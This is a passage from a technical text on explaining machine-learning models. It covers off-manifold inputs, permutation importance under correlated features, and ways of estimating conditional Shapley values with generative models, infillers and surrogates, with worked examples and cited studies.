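Both compromises need a way to measure how unusual an input is, and one way is to estimate the density of the data at that input. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. Taufiq and colleagues note that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ data points and $d$ features. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one feature, 64 times as much with 20, and 67 million times as much with 100. For larger inputs they use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data like its training data and provides a lower bound on the density.

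A second way is to train a classifier to distinguish real inputs from artificial ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns an input a probability $c$ of being real, the data density there is $c/(1-c)$ times the density of the artificial inputs, so a probability of 0.9 means that real inputs are nine times as dense. Yeh and colleagues trained such a classifier in 74 seconds, while the surrogate they used for conditional removal took 2,976 seconds.

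A third measure is the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Analysts often calculate this distance from the activations in one of the model's later layers, so that two inputs are near each other when the model represents them similarly.

These measures can disagree even when each is exact. In the running example, $(3, 3)$ combines two extreme values that go together, while $(1, -1)$ combines two ordinary values that rarely go together. Suppose the classifier's artificial inputs are real inputs with the features shuffled, and the model is $f = x_1$, so its only internal value is $x_1$.

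| Measure | $(3, 3)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| density, relative to the peak | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| classifier's probability of being real | 99% | 3% |
| density of $x_1$ alone, relative to its peak | 1% | 61% |

The inputs $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same density. The classifier accepts $(3, 3)$ and rejects $(1, -1)$, because shuffling often produces mismatched values but seldom two matching extremes. The last row measures how crowded the model's internal values are around each input, and there $(1, -1)$ is the ordinary input, with many close neighbours. The classifier is more useful for detecting broken correlations, and the last measure for judging how far this model is extrapolating.

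How the data are scaled also affects which inputs count as unusual. Replacing income with its logarithm changes which incomes have the highest density, and changing a column's units can change which neighbours are nearest. Classifiers trained to tell real inputs from artificial ones learn to recognise different kinds of unusual input, depending on how the artificial ones are made. Taufiq and colleagues altered randomly chosen features of real records, whereas Yeh and colleagues mixed real inputs with a baseline.

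Restricting the draws is less sensitive to errors in the density than multiplying by it, because only the boundary of the region matters. In a simulation with 50 features, Taufiq and colleagues tested the exact density and estimates of very different quality. The restricted method ranked the correct feature first for 78% to 81% of inputs in every case. An averaged version of Yeh and colleagues' method did so for 10% to 18%.

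With many features, density and distance can both make the average input, a popular baseline, look more typical than it is. Suppose a dataset has 100 unrelated features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical record is about 10 units from the all-average input but about 14 from another typical record. The all-average input has the highest density and is closer to most records than they are to one another, although almost no record is close to average on every feature. A classifier could learn to reject it, but only if the artificial inputs used in training included others like it.

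## Permutation importance with correlated features

Permutation importance ranks features by how much worse a model's predictions become when an analyst scrambles one column of the data. It applies marginal removal to a whole dataset at once, so when features are correlated it can produce off-manifold inputs in large numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every case and record its average error.
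2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ among the cases, leaving the other features and the correct answers in place.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled data and record the average error again.
4. Subtract the old error from the new one. Repeat with other shuffles and average the results.

For one shuffle, the score is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

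where $L$ is the loss, $y_i$ is the correct answer for case $i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is that case with its shuffled value of feature $j$.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the cases, and Breiman shuffled a variable among the cases that the tree had not seen. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from 16 of their votes. Shuffling one vote tripled the error, and a forest that used only that vote was about as accurate as one that used all 16.

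In a diabetes dataset, variable 2 had the highest permutation importance, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered this to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical, a forest uses both about equally, so shuffling either one raises the error, even though adding one to a forest that already has the other doesn't lower it.

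Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the original error, instead of subtracting, and call the ratio *model reliance*. A value of 1 means shuffling doesn't change the error, and a value of 2 means it doubles the error. The ratio depends on how accurate the model was before shuffling. If shuffling adds 2 to the error, model reliance is 3 when the original error was 1 and 21 when it was 0.1.

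### Rows that cannot exist

An analyst who shuffles the weights of three people might get these rows:

| Person | Height | Real weight | Shuffled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 185 cm | 84 kg | 8 kg |
| child | 120 cm | 23 kg | 84 kg |
| infant | 70 cm | 8 kg | 23 kg |

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

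Sometimes one column is calculated from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes data in which a density feature equals $\log_{10}(\text{size}/(\text{width} \times \text{length}))$. If an image has a size of 1,000, a width of 0.1 and a length of 0.2, its density feature is 4.7. If shuffling replaces the size with 100, the density feature should fall to 3.7, but the row still contains 4.7.

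The running example has milder dependence, with a correlation of 0.8. The two features differ by more than 2 in about 0.2% of real cases and in 16% of shuffled ones. Because such cases are rare in the real data, they provide little evidence of what a model should predict there, but the model's errors on them count fully towards the score.

### Three scores for the same feature

Suppose the outcome in the running example is $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of both features and has variance $\sigma^2$. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ then has the lowest possible average squared error, $\sigma^2$. We can measure the importance of feature 1 in three ways.

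*Shuffling freely* replaces $X_1$ with $X_1'$, the value from an unrelated case. The model's error becomes $X_1 - X_1' + \varepsilon$. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so the average squared error is $1 + 1 + \sigma^2$, a rise of 2.

*Shuffling within levels of feature 2* exchanges values only between cases with the same $x_2$. Since $X_1 = 0.8X_2 + 0.6Z$, this changes only the noise term $Z$. The shuffled value differs from the real one by $0.6(Z - Z')$, which has variance $0.36 \times 2$, so the rise is 0.72.

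*Dropping feature 1 and refitting* leaves a model with only $x_2$. Its best prediction is $0.8x_2$, which misses the $0.6Z$, so the error rises by 0.36. Shuffling within levels raises the error twice as much because the prediction loses the right $Z$ and also gains another case's $Z'$. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a factor of ½ in its definition of conditional permutation importance, which makes the two scores equal here.

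Feature 2 scores 0 each time. The model ignores it, and refitting without it gives the same model again.

For a correlation of $\rho$, the three scores for feature 1 are $2$, $2(1-\rho^2)$ and $1-\rho^2$:

| Correlation | Shuffled freely | Shuffled within levels | Dropped and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The free-shuffle score stays at 2 in every row, so correlation alone doesn't inflate it. Hooker and colleagues show that a linear model with weight $\beta_j$ on a feature gives that feature a score of $2\beta_j^2$ times its variance. Many of the shuffled inputs are off-manifold, but a linear model of the right form applies the same weights to them as to real data. Shuffling inflates the score only if the model behaves differently where it has no data.

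### Which models overrate correlated features

Hooker and colleagues tested this with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 had no effect, and features 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only features 1 and 2 were ever correlated. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 cases at a time and averaged the resulting rankings.

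Without correlation, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.9, it still ranked them correctly for the linear regressions. For the forests and neural networks, it ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, which have the same weight as 1 and 2, and often above feature 9, which has a larger weight.

More data reduced this overrating but removed it only when the correlation was weak. In another version, Hooker and colleagues lowered the weights of features 1 and 2 to 0.8, so that their correct average rank was 4 on a scale where 10 is most important. When the correlation was strong, more data brought the average rank down, but not below 5, even with 5,000 cases. Ranks don't measure how much the scores rose, but analysts often use them to decide which features to keep. Someone who repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked feature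 could keep two nearly redundant features and lose a more useful one.

To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues trained forests on a problem much like the running example, where the outcome was $x_1$ plus noise and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 0.9. The forests' output depended on $x_1$ where there were data, as it should. It also changed with $x_2$ in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low.

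This happens because a tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. A leaf that covers an empty corner has to extend to the nearest cases. Those cases may come from one end of the data if the tree reached the leaf by splitting on $x_1$, and from the other end if it split on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ can therefore switch the prediction between a high average and a low one, which gives the irrelevant feature a positive score.

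Predictions from neural networks trained on separate samples differed much more in corners of the feature space that contained no data than elsewhere, and these differences add to the error after shuffling.

But Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation and found inflated scores only for the forests. The neural networks' scores stayed close to those they gave when the features were uncorrelated. The networks' mean squared error was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so they had presumably learned something very close to the true linear function and extended it into the corners. The bias seems to depend on how a particular network extrapolates, which test accuracy doesn't fully measure.

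Their results on Boston house prices reversed the pattern. Random forests were much less affected than a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Freely shuffling ZN, a residential zoning feature, raised the regression's average squared error by about 220, while predicting the average price for every house would have given an error of only about 84. The forests were probably less affected because they average training outcomes, so their predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, while a product of two mismatched features can become very large.

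### Shuffling among similar cases

Strobl and colleagues proposed *conditional permutation* for random forests in 2008. As Hooker and colleagues describe it, the method works on each tree separately:

1. Collect all the cut points that the tree uses on features other than $j$.
2. Use them to divide the cases into cells.
3. Shuffle feature $j$ only within each cell and measure the rise in error.

The result depends on how narrow the cells are. In the running example, dividing the cases at $x_2 = 0$ lowers feature 1's score from 2 to 1.19, and dividing them into quarters lowers it to 0.90. Only very narrow cells bring it close to 0.72. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that with many features the cells must be wide to contain enough cases, so the model may still have to extrapolate a long way.

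*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) explains a version that Molnar and colleagues developed for any model. This version divides the data into groups within which the features have similar distributions, shuffles the feature inside each group, and measures the change in loss. For pregnancy, the groups could be men and women. The analyst can read each group's score separately, which might show that pregnancy matters a great deal among women and not at all among men. The method assumes that the data separate into such groups, which is more realistic for sex and pregnancy than for height and weight.

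Another way to keep the correlation is to shuffle only the part of feature $j$ that the other features can't predict. Fisher and colleagues' version predicts the feature from the rest, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, and adds them back to the predictions. In the running example, the case $(1, 1)$ has a predicted $x_1$ of 0.8 and a prediction error of 0.2. If it receives an error of −0.5 from another case, its new $x_1$ is 0.3.

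Borgonovo and colleagues found that shuffling the prediction errors can still push values outside their possible range. To avoid this, they first convert each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, then shuffle the errors and convert the results back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, which is the kind of dependence found in a joint normal distribution.

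In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional score for features 1 and 2 falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. The new method came close to these scores for the linear regressions and neural networks, and varied more for the forests. But the simulation used a Gaussian copula, so it met the method's assumption exactly. The assumption fails badly for the sine and cosine that encoded the date in the bicycle model. Neither helps predict the other's average, so the method would shuffle them freely and create impossible dates.

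In the Boston regression, the method reduced ZN's score from about 220 to 0.72. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried *knockoffs*, artificial columns that imitate the correlations of the real ones without adding information about the outcome. With knockoffs, after the same conversion to a normal scale, ZN scored 54. Both techniques are meant to preserve the dependence between features, so the gap suggests that estimating that dependence is itself a serious source of error.

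### Training a second model

Leave-one-covariate-out deletes the column and retrains the model, so it uses no shuffled rows. *Permute-and-refit* shuffles the column in the training data and trains a new model, which can learn that the column is useless. This also gives 0.36 in the running example. According to Hooker and colleagues, keeping the column makes the comparison statistically fairer because both models have the same number of inputs.

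Both procedures require an extra round of training per feature, and both measure how useful a feature is to a learning algorithm rather than how much the original model uses it. These two quantities can differ considerably. When Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest, temperature ranked high under Breiman's method and low under permute-and-refit. The other features presumably supplied much of the same information, so the low ranking doesn't mean that cyclists ignore the temperature.

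Permute-and-refit can also find importance where there is none. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to ten real ones and gave each a correlation of 0.7 with one of the ten. The noise features added no information about the outcome beyond what was in the real ones, so a test at the 5% level should have called them important about 5% of the time. With shuffled columns, the test called them important much more often in many settings, especially when there were many noise features. Shuffling had also broken their correlation with the real features. Drawing replacement values conditionally on the real features brought the rate back to about 5%, as did using knockoffs. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend both drawing replacement values conditionally and training a new model.

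### When both duplicates score zero

If two columns are identical, shuffling one within levels of the other changes nothing, and a model refitted without one can use the other, so both columns score zero even if they are the best predictors in the dataset. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns of the same effect in features that are highly dependent but not identical. An analyst who deletes every feature with a score near zero could therefore lose all the information the duplicates share. Deleting one feature at a time and recalculating the scores after each deletion would avoid this.

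Free shuffling doesn't solve the problem because its scores, like marginal Shapley values, depend on which of many equally accurate models the analyst has. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, their scores are 2 and 0 for the model $x_1$, but 0.5 each for the model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$.

Fisher and colleagues address this kind of ambiguity by reporting *model class reliance*, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models in a chosen class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. For models that divide a total weight of 1 between the duplicates, the rise in error from shuffling feature 1 can range from 0 to 2, because an accurate model can ignore feature 1 or depend on it completely. Fisher and colleagues used such ranges to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably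 not its dominant factors. They say that computing the range for neural networks remains an open problem.

A simpler remedy is to score correlated features together, an approach that *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) develops. Shuffling the two duplicates in the same order gives a score of 2 for either model. However, the analyst has to choose the groups and gets no separate score for each feature in a group. Hooker and colleagues say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then refit the model.

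Borgonovo and colleagues also tried moving a feature only slightly from its real value and measuring the slope of the model's response. An index based on the squared slope gave features 1 and 2 the same importance as features 3 to 5, with or without correlation. This index avoids most of the extrapolation without lowering a feature's importance for sharing information with other features. A related index, based on the squared change in the output, got both the scores and the ranking wrong.

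### Testing whether a score is above zero

A score from a finite dataset is rarely exactly zero, so a scientist needs a way to tell a small effect from chance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) explains that, for conditional permutation, a nonzero true score means the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. A true score of zero doesn't generally show that the feature has no such information, because the model may have failed to use it.

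Suppose training on the running example had produced the model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ instead of $x_1$. Shuffling feature 2 freely would raise the average squared error by 0.4, although feature 2 adds no information about the outcome once feature 1 is known. Shuffling it only among cases with the same $x_1$ would not raise the error, because the shuffled data would have the same distribution as the real data. With the correct model $x_1$, feature 2 would score zero whatever replacement values the analyst chose. Either a good model or good replacement values is therefore enough to recognise an irrelevant feature. Statisticians call this *double robustness*, and *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) examines it for conditional permutation.

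Removing an irrelevant feature may barely change the loss on any example, which makes the usual formulas for statistical error unreliable. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), earlier methods either add a margin to the estimated variance or use a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks, and they need separate data for testing. The paper proposes a test with finite-sample guarantees, so it is valid even when the dataset isn't very large.

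*MinShap* (2026) adds features in several random orders and scores each feature by the smallest improvement it makes in any of them. In the running example, feature 1 scores 0.36 and feature 2 scores 0. The test controls false positives if it samples enough orders, but each extra order makes real effects harder to detect. It works best when few features matter, because at least one order should place all of them before the feature being tested. Duplicate features still score zero, because each adds nothing once the other is included.

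*TRIP* (2025) tests whether correlation has inflated an ordinary permutation score. In a simulation with two correlated features, both had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, which is very strong evidence of inflation by the test's standard. The study illustrates the inflation by comparing ordinary scores with conditional ones. But in the running example, the ordinary score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.72 without any extrapolation error, so a gap between the two doesn't prove that the ordinary score is wrong.

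*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides statistical inference for a global score based on conditional Shapley values, which measure something different from conditional permutation. If the score divides up the output variance in the running example, feature 1 gets 0.68 and feature 2 gets 0.32. A confidence interval for feature 2's score that excludes zero would show that the feature is informative on its own or alongside some of the other features, but not that it adds anything once all the other features are known.

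## Filling in removed features with generative models and learned surrogates

Conditional removal averages a model's output over cases that match the input on every kept feature. In the running example, this average is 0.8 when only $x_2 = 1$ is known, calculated from the formula that generated the data. Nobody has such a formula for real data, and a dataset may contain no other case with the same kept values.

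An analyst can estimate the average by drawing plausible values for the removed features, running the model on each completed input and averaging the outputs. Alternatively, the analyst can train a surrogate, a second model that predicts the first model's output from the kept features alone.

### Drawing from an estimated distribution

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) replaced KernelSHAP's independent draws with draws from an estimate of the conditional distribution and left the rest of the method unchanged. They tried three ways of estimating that distribution.

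The *Gaussian* estimator assumes that the features have a joint normal distribution. It takes their averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ from the training data. From these it calculates $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$, the weights of the linear regression that predicts the removed features from the kept ones. The removed features then follow a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \mu_{\bar S} + B(x_S - \mu_S) \quad \text{and covariance } \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S \bar S}.$$

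In the running example, $B$ is 0.8, so $x_1$ has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. These values are exact because the data are normal.

The *copula* estimator does the same after converting the features to a normal scale using their ranks, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for permutation importance. It can therefore handle skewed features, but it still assumes a Gaussian copula.

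The *empirical* estimator makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It gives each training case a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between that case and the input on the kept features, scaled to account for their spread and correlation. It then combines the input's kept values with each case's removed values, runs the model and takes the weighted average. A recent variant in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) draws from the $k$ training cases nearest to the input on the kept features.

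The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how close a case has to be to carry much weight. In the running example, with unlimited data, the estimate of $v(\{2\})$ is $0.8/(1+\sigma^2)$, which gives 0.79 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.4 for $\sigma = 1$, and approaches the marginal value of 0 as $\sigma$ grows. A small bandwidth is more accurate on average but makes less use of the data. With 2,000 cases and $\sigma = 0.1$, the weights would add up to only about 120, where a perfect match counts as 1. The shortage gets worse as more features are kept, so Aas and colleagues also tried using the empirical estimator for sets of up to three kept features and the Gaussian or copula estimator for larger sets.

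They tested the estimators on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. In the hardest test, a tree-based model took ten skewed features with many extreme values as input.

| Estimator | Average error in Shapley values |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (marginal draws) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| empirical | 0.307 |
| empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

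Surprisingly, the copula did worse than the plain Gaussian on data that are far from normal. In other tests, on data that formed two separate clusters, the empirical estimator beat both. A normal distribution fitted to two distant clusters puts much of its probability in the empty space between them.

The large errors for KernelSHAP show that marginal draws approximate conditional Shapley values poorly, which matters only to someone who wants conditional ones. But the choice between marginal and conditional values can matter a lot in practice. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined estimator lowered it most according to KernelSHAP. The true Shapley values for the mortgage data were unknown, so they trusted the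 combined estimator because of its results in simulations.

### Learning to generate the missing values

Neural networks can learn more complicated distributions. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each case into a short code and learns to rebuild the case from it. They added a second encoder that receives only the kept features and learns to predict a distribution over codes close to the one the full case would give. To fill in the removed features, the method draws a code $z$ from this second encoder and decodes it:

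$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz,$$

where $r$ is the second encoder and $p$ the decoder. One trained autoencoder serves every set $S$, and because it describes only the data, it can help explain any number of models trained on them.

To illustrate why they wanted conditional averages, Frye and colleagues also simulated 10,000 records with 20 features. The features in each record were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the first five features read the opposite value. An outlier-detection model identified these records perfectly, and a correct explanation should give the five odd features the highest scores. With marginal removal, explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the readings had little noise, and for two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional removal failed far less often.

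Marginal removal did badly because it creates outliers of its own by combining features from records whose hidden value is 0 with features from records whose hidden value is 1. The example is convincing for this question, which is about a broken correlation, but it doesn't test the autoencoder because Frye and colleagues calculated the conditional averages from the known distribution.

### Infilling parts of a photograph

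Occlusion slides a patch of fixed colour across an image and records how much the prediction changes at each position. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) instead averaged the prediction over plausible contents for the patch, given the rest of the image. They applied this to photographs and brain MRI scans to map the areas that counted for or against a class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this approach reduces the problem of off-manifold inputs but requires a model of the conditional distribution.

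Later methods took that model from research on photo editing, where *infillers* (or inpainters) reconstruct missing parts of a picture. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) introduced FIDO-CA, which searches for a small region that keeps the classifier's prediction high when an infiller replaces everything else. In a photograph of a tench, it highlighted part of the net around the fish, which an earlier method had left out. The paper hypothesizes that FIDO-CA finds compact areas of context that matter to the classifier.

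That may be right, since photographs of tench often show how someone caught them. But FIDO-CA keeps whatever leads to a high prediction after infilling, so it may also have kept the net because it helps the infiller generate a convincing fish. The map alone can't show whether the classifier or the infiller was using the net.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) adds an infiller to existing attribution methods, including LIME, which otherwise greys out parts of the picture. On scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, LIME's repeated heatmaps for the same photograph were more alike with infilling than without it. The infiller also reconstructs these kinds of picture well. This consistency is useful, but an infiller that makes the same mistake every time would also produce stable heatmaps.

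More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) uses one to study Sybil, a neural network that predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer from a chest scan. The diffusion model fills in a missing region of the scan and leaves the rest exactly as it was, so accidental changes elsewhere can't affect the prediction.

### What the infiller puts back

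Suppose a classifier assigns a 95% probability of "tench" to a photograph of an angler holding a tench, and would assign 5% to the same scene without the fish. The measured effect of removing the fish could be close to zero or about 90 percentage points, depending on whether the infiller replaces it with another tench or with background.

| What replaces the fish | Average probability of "tench" | Score for the fish |
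|---|---|---|
| background, every time | 5% | 90 points |
| a tench in 7 of 10 fills, otherwise background | 68% | 27 points |
| a tench, every time | 95% | 0 points |

If seven in ten real photographs with these surroundings contain a tench, then 27 points is the correct conditional answer. It is low because the angler and the net already reveal most of what the fish would. If the infiller always draws a tench, the score of zero is an estimation error. A better infiller would correct that error but would not raise the 27 points. Removing the angler and net along with the fish, as the Shapley value does for some sets, would show that the fish matters.

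The paper that added infilling to LIME suggests that conditioning the infiller on the image's class could improve results further, presumably by making the infilled images more realistic. But an infiller conditioned on the class "tench" would be likely to draw a tench in the removed region, and the explanation would then use the information that removal is supposed to withhold.

An infiller can also introduce evidence for another class. If it replaces a wolf's head with a dog's, the probability of "wolf" falls and that of "dog" rises. The analyst might conclude that the wolf's head was strong evidence against "dog," although part of the change comes from the dog's head the infiller added. Averaging over many fills in realistic proportions would give dog heads only their proper weight, but the result from a single fill depends on which fill happens to be drawn.

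The running example shows how much an estimate can depend on which values are drawn. When $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so 95% of single draws lie between about −0.4 and 2.0. Feature 2's conditional Shapley value is half of $v(\{2\})$, so an estimate from one draw would usually fall between −0.2 and 1.0. The correct value is 0.4. With 250 draws, the standard error of $v(\{2\})$ is only 0.04.

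Always using the most plausible value removes the randomness but can introduce a systematic error. If the model were $f = x_1^2$, the most plausible value, 0.8, would give an output of 0.64. The correct average is $0.8^2 + 0.36 = 1$, because the average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, here 0.36. An infiller that produces one best reconstruction per image has the same problem, however realistic the reconstruction looks.

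### Predicting the output from part of the input

A surrogate avoids generating anything. The analyst takes real cases, hides a random set of features in each, and trains a model $g$ to predict the original model's output from what remains. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_S, S))^2\bigr].$$

To see why this leads to conditional removal, consider one set $S$ with particular kept values $x_S$. Let $m$ be the average of $f(X)$ over all cases with those values, and let $c$ be the surrogate's prediction. Then

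$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-c)^2 \mid x_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-m)^2 \mid x_S\bigr] + 2(m-c)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f-m \mid x_S\bigr] + (m-c)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because $m$ is the conditional average of $f$. The first term doesn't depend on the surrogate, so only the last term is left to minimise, and it is smallest when $c = m$. A flexible enough surrogate with enough data will therefore approach $v(S)$ for every $S$ at once.

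The argument requires $S$ to be chosen independently of the case. Otherwise, knowing which features are hidden would reveal something about their values, and the surrogate would learn a different average.

Frye and colleagues trained a surrogate of this kind as well as the autoencoder. They replaced hidden features with −1, a value that didn't occur in the data, and drew the sets with the probabilities in the Shapley formula. Then they measured the average squared gap between $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$ on new cases:

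| Data | Marginal draws | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't score zero, because the kept features don't fully determine the output. The drug data had only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could use exact matches to estimate the lowest possible score. Subtracting it leaves the average squared error in $v(S)$, which is 0.0005 for the surrogate, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0198 for marginal draws. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model as the autoencoder for equally precise Shapley values, but every new model needs its own surrogate.

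A surrogate learns only from the model's outputs on real cases, so the model's behavior on off-manifold inputs can't affect it. But after training, the explanation uses the original model only for the full input, and any mistake the surrogate makes looks like a fact about that model. Suppose a badly trained surrogate in the running example returned 0.5 for $v(\{2\})$ instead of 0.8. The Shapley values would be $(0.75, 0.25)$, which are also the correct values if the correlation between the features is 0.5. They would still add up to 1, so checking their sum wouldn't reveal the mistake. The surrogate's loss wouldn't reveal it either, because the lowest possible loss is unknown on most real data.

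### Selectors that give away the answer

L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and selects a fixed number of features, and a predictor is trained to reproduce the original model's output from only those features. The predictor receives zeros in place of the rest (*Explainability as statistical inference*, 2022). After training, L2X runs the selector once for each explanation, whereas SHAP and LIME run the model many times. On four synthetic datasets with known relevant features, L2X was the best or among the best of the methods compared.

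Covert and colleagues point out that L2X's predictor is implicitly a surrogate. They add that L2X's interpretation in terms of information holds only if the predictor gives the true probabilities of the label given the selected features and the original model is optimal. L2X's training makes the first condition harder to meet, because the selector's choice of features depends on the input.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that a model outputs 0 or 1 and that features 3 and 4 have nothing to do with its output. The selector could learn to pick feature 3 whenever the output is 1 and feature 4 whenever it is 0. The predictor would learn to ignore the features' values and answer 1 when given feature 3 and 0 when given feature 4. The two networks would reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the explanations would be worthless because they would name only irrelevant features.

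*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that existing methods that train a selector and predictor together can encode predictions in this way. They can also miss features that determine which other features matter. For example, a model might use temperature in summer and rainfall in winter. The selector receives the season as an input, so it can pick the relevant one without selecting the season itself.

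REAL-X, the paper's alternative, trains the predictor on random selections instead of the selector's choices. This prevents the predictor from learning a code, so the selector has to pick features whose values are informative. A similar predictor, EVAL-X, independently evaluates the selections. In the paper's tests, REAL-X picked features like the season in synthetic data, and its selections on images scored better on EVAL-X than those of other methods.

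The comparison on EVAL-X is somewhat biased towards REAL-X, since both use predictors trained with random selections. But a selector that communicates by code should fail the test, because a person reading the explanation doesn't know the code either. Radiologists also ranked the methods' explanations for predictions of whether a chest X-ray showed an enlarged heart, and this check doesn't depend on any surrogate.

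### Training a network to output the scores

Even with a good surrogate, exact Shapley values require $v(S)$ for every set. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains another network that takes an input and returns all its Shapley values in one run. Calculating thousands of exact examples to learn from would be very expensive, so the method uses a weighted fit like LIME's, with the weights that give the Shapley value. Among all scores that add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, the Shapley values minimise

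$$\sum_{S \neq \varnothing, D} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

In the running example with conditional removal, the two sets with one feature have equal weight. Their values are 1 and 0.8, but the scores must add up to 1, so the fit can't match both. The scores $(0.6, 0.4)$ miss each value by 0.4, and no other pair that adds up to 1 fits better. FastSHAP trains its network to make this kind of error small over many inputs and random sets, so the training never requires a correct Shapley value.

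In the paper's comparison, methods that estimate each explanation separately needed 200 to 2,000 times as many model evaluations to reach the same accuracy. That reduction applies after training, so it matters most to someone with many predictions to explain. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) addresses the same problem for image classifiers that divide a picture into 196 patches, which form about $10^{59}$ possible sets, too many to evaluate one by one.

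FastSHAP works with any method of removing features, but its accuracy is relative to the value function it uses. If that function comes from a surrogate, the explanation contains both the surrogate's errors and those of the network that estimates the Shapley values.

### Comparing the estimators

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough comparison for tabular data in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They simulated eight normally distributed features with varying correlations, trained models on 1,000 cases and explained 250 predictions. Besides the estimators above, they tried fitting a separate regression for each of the 254 subsets that contain some but not all of the features.

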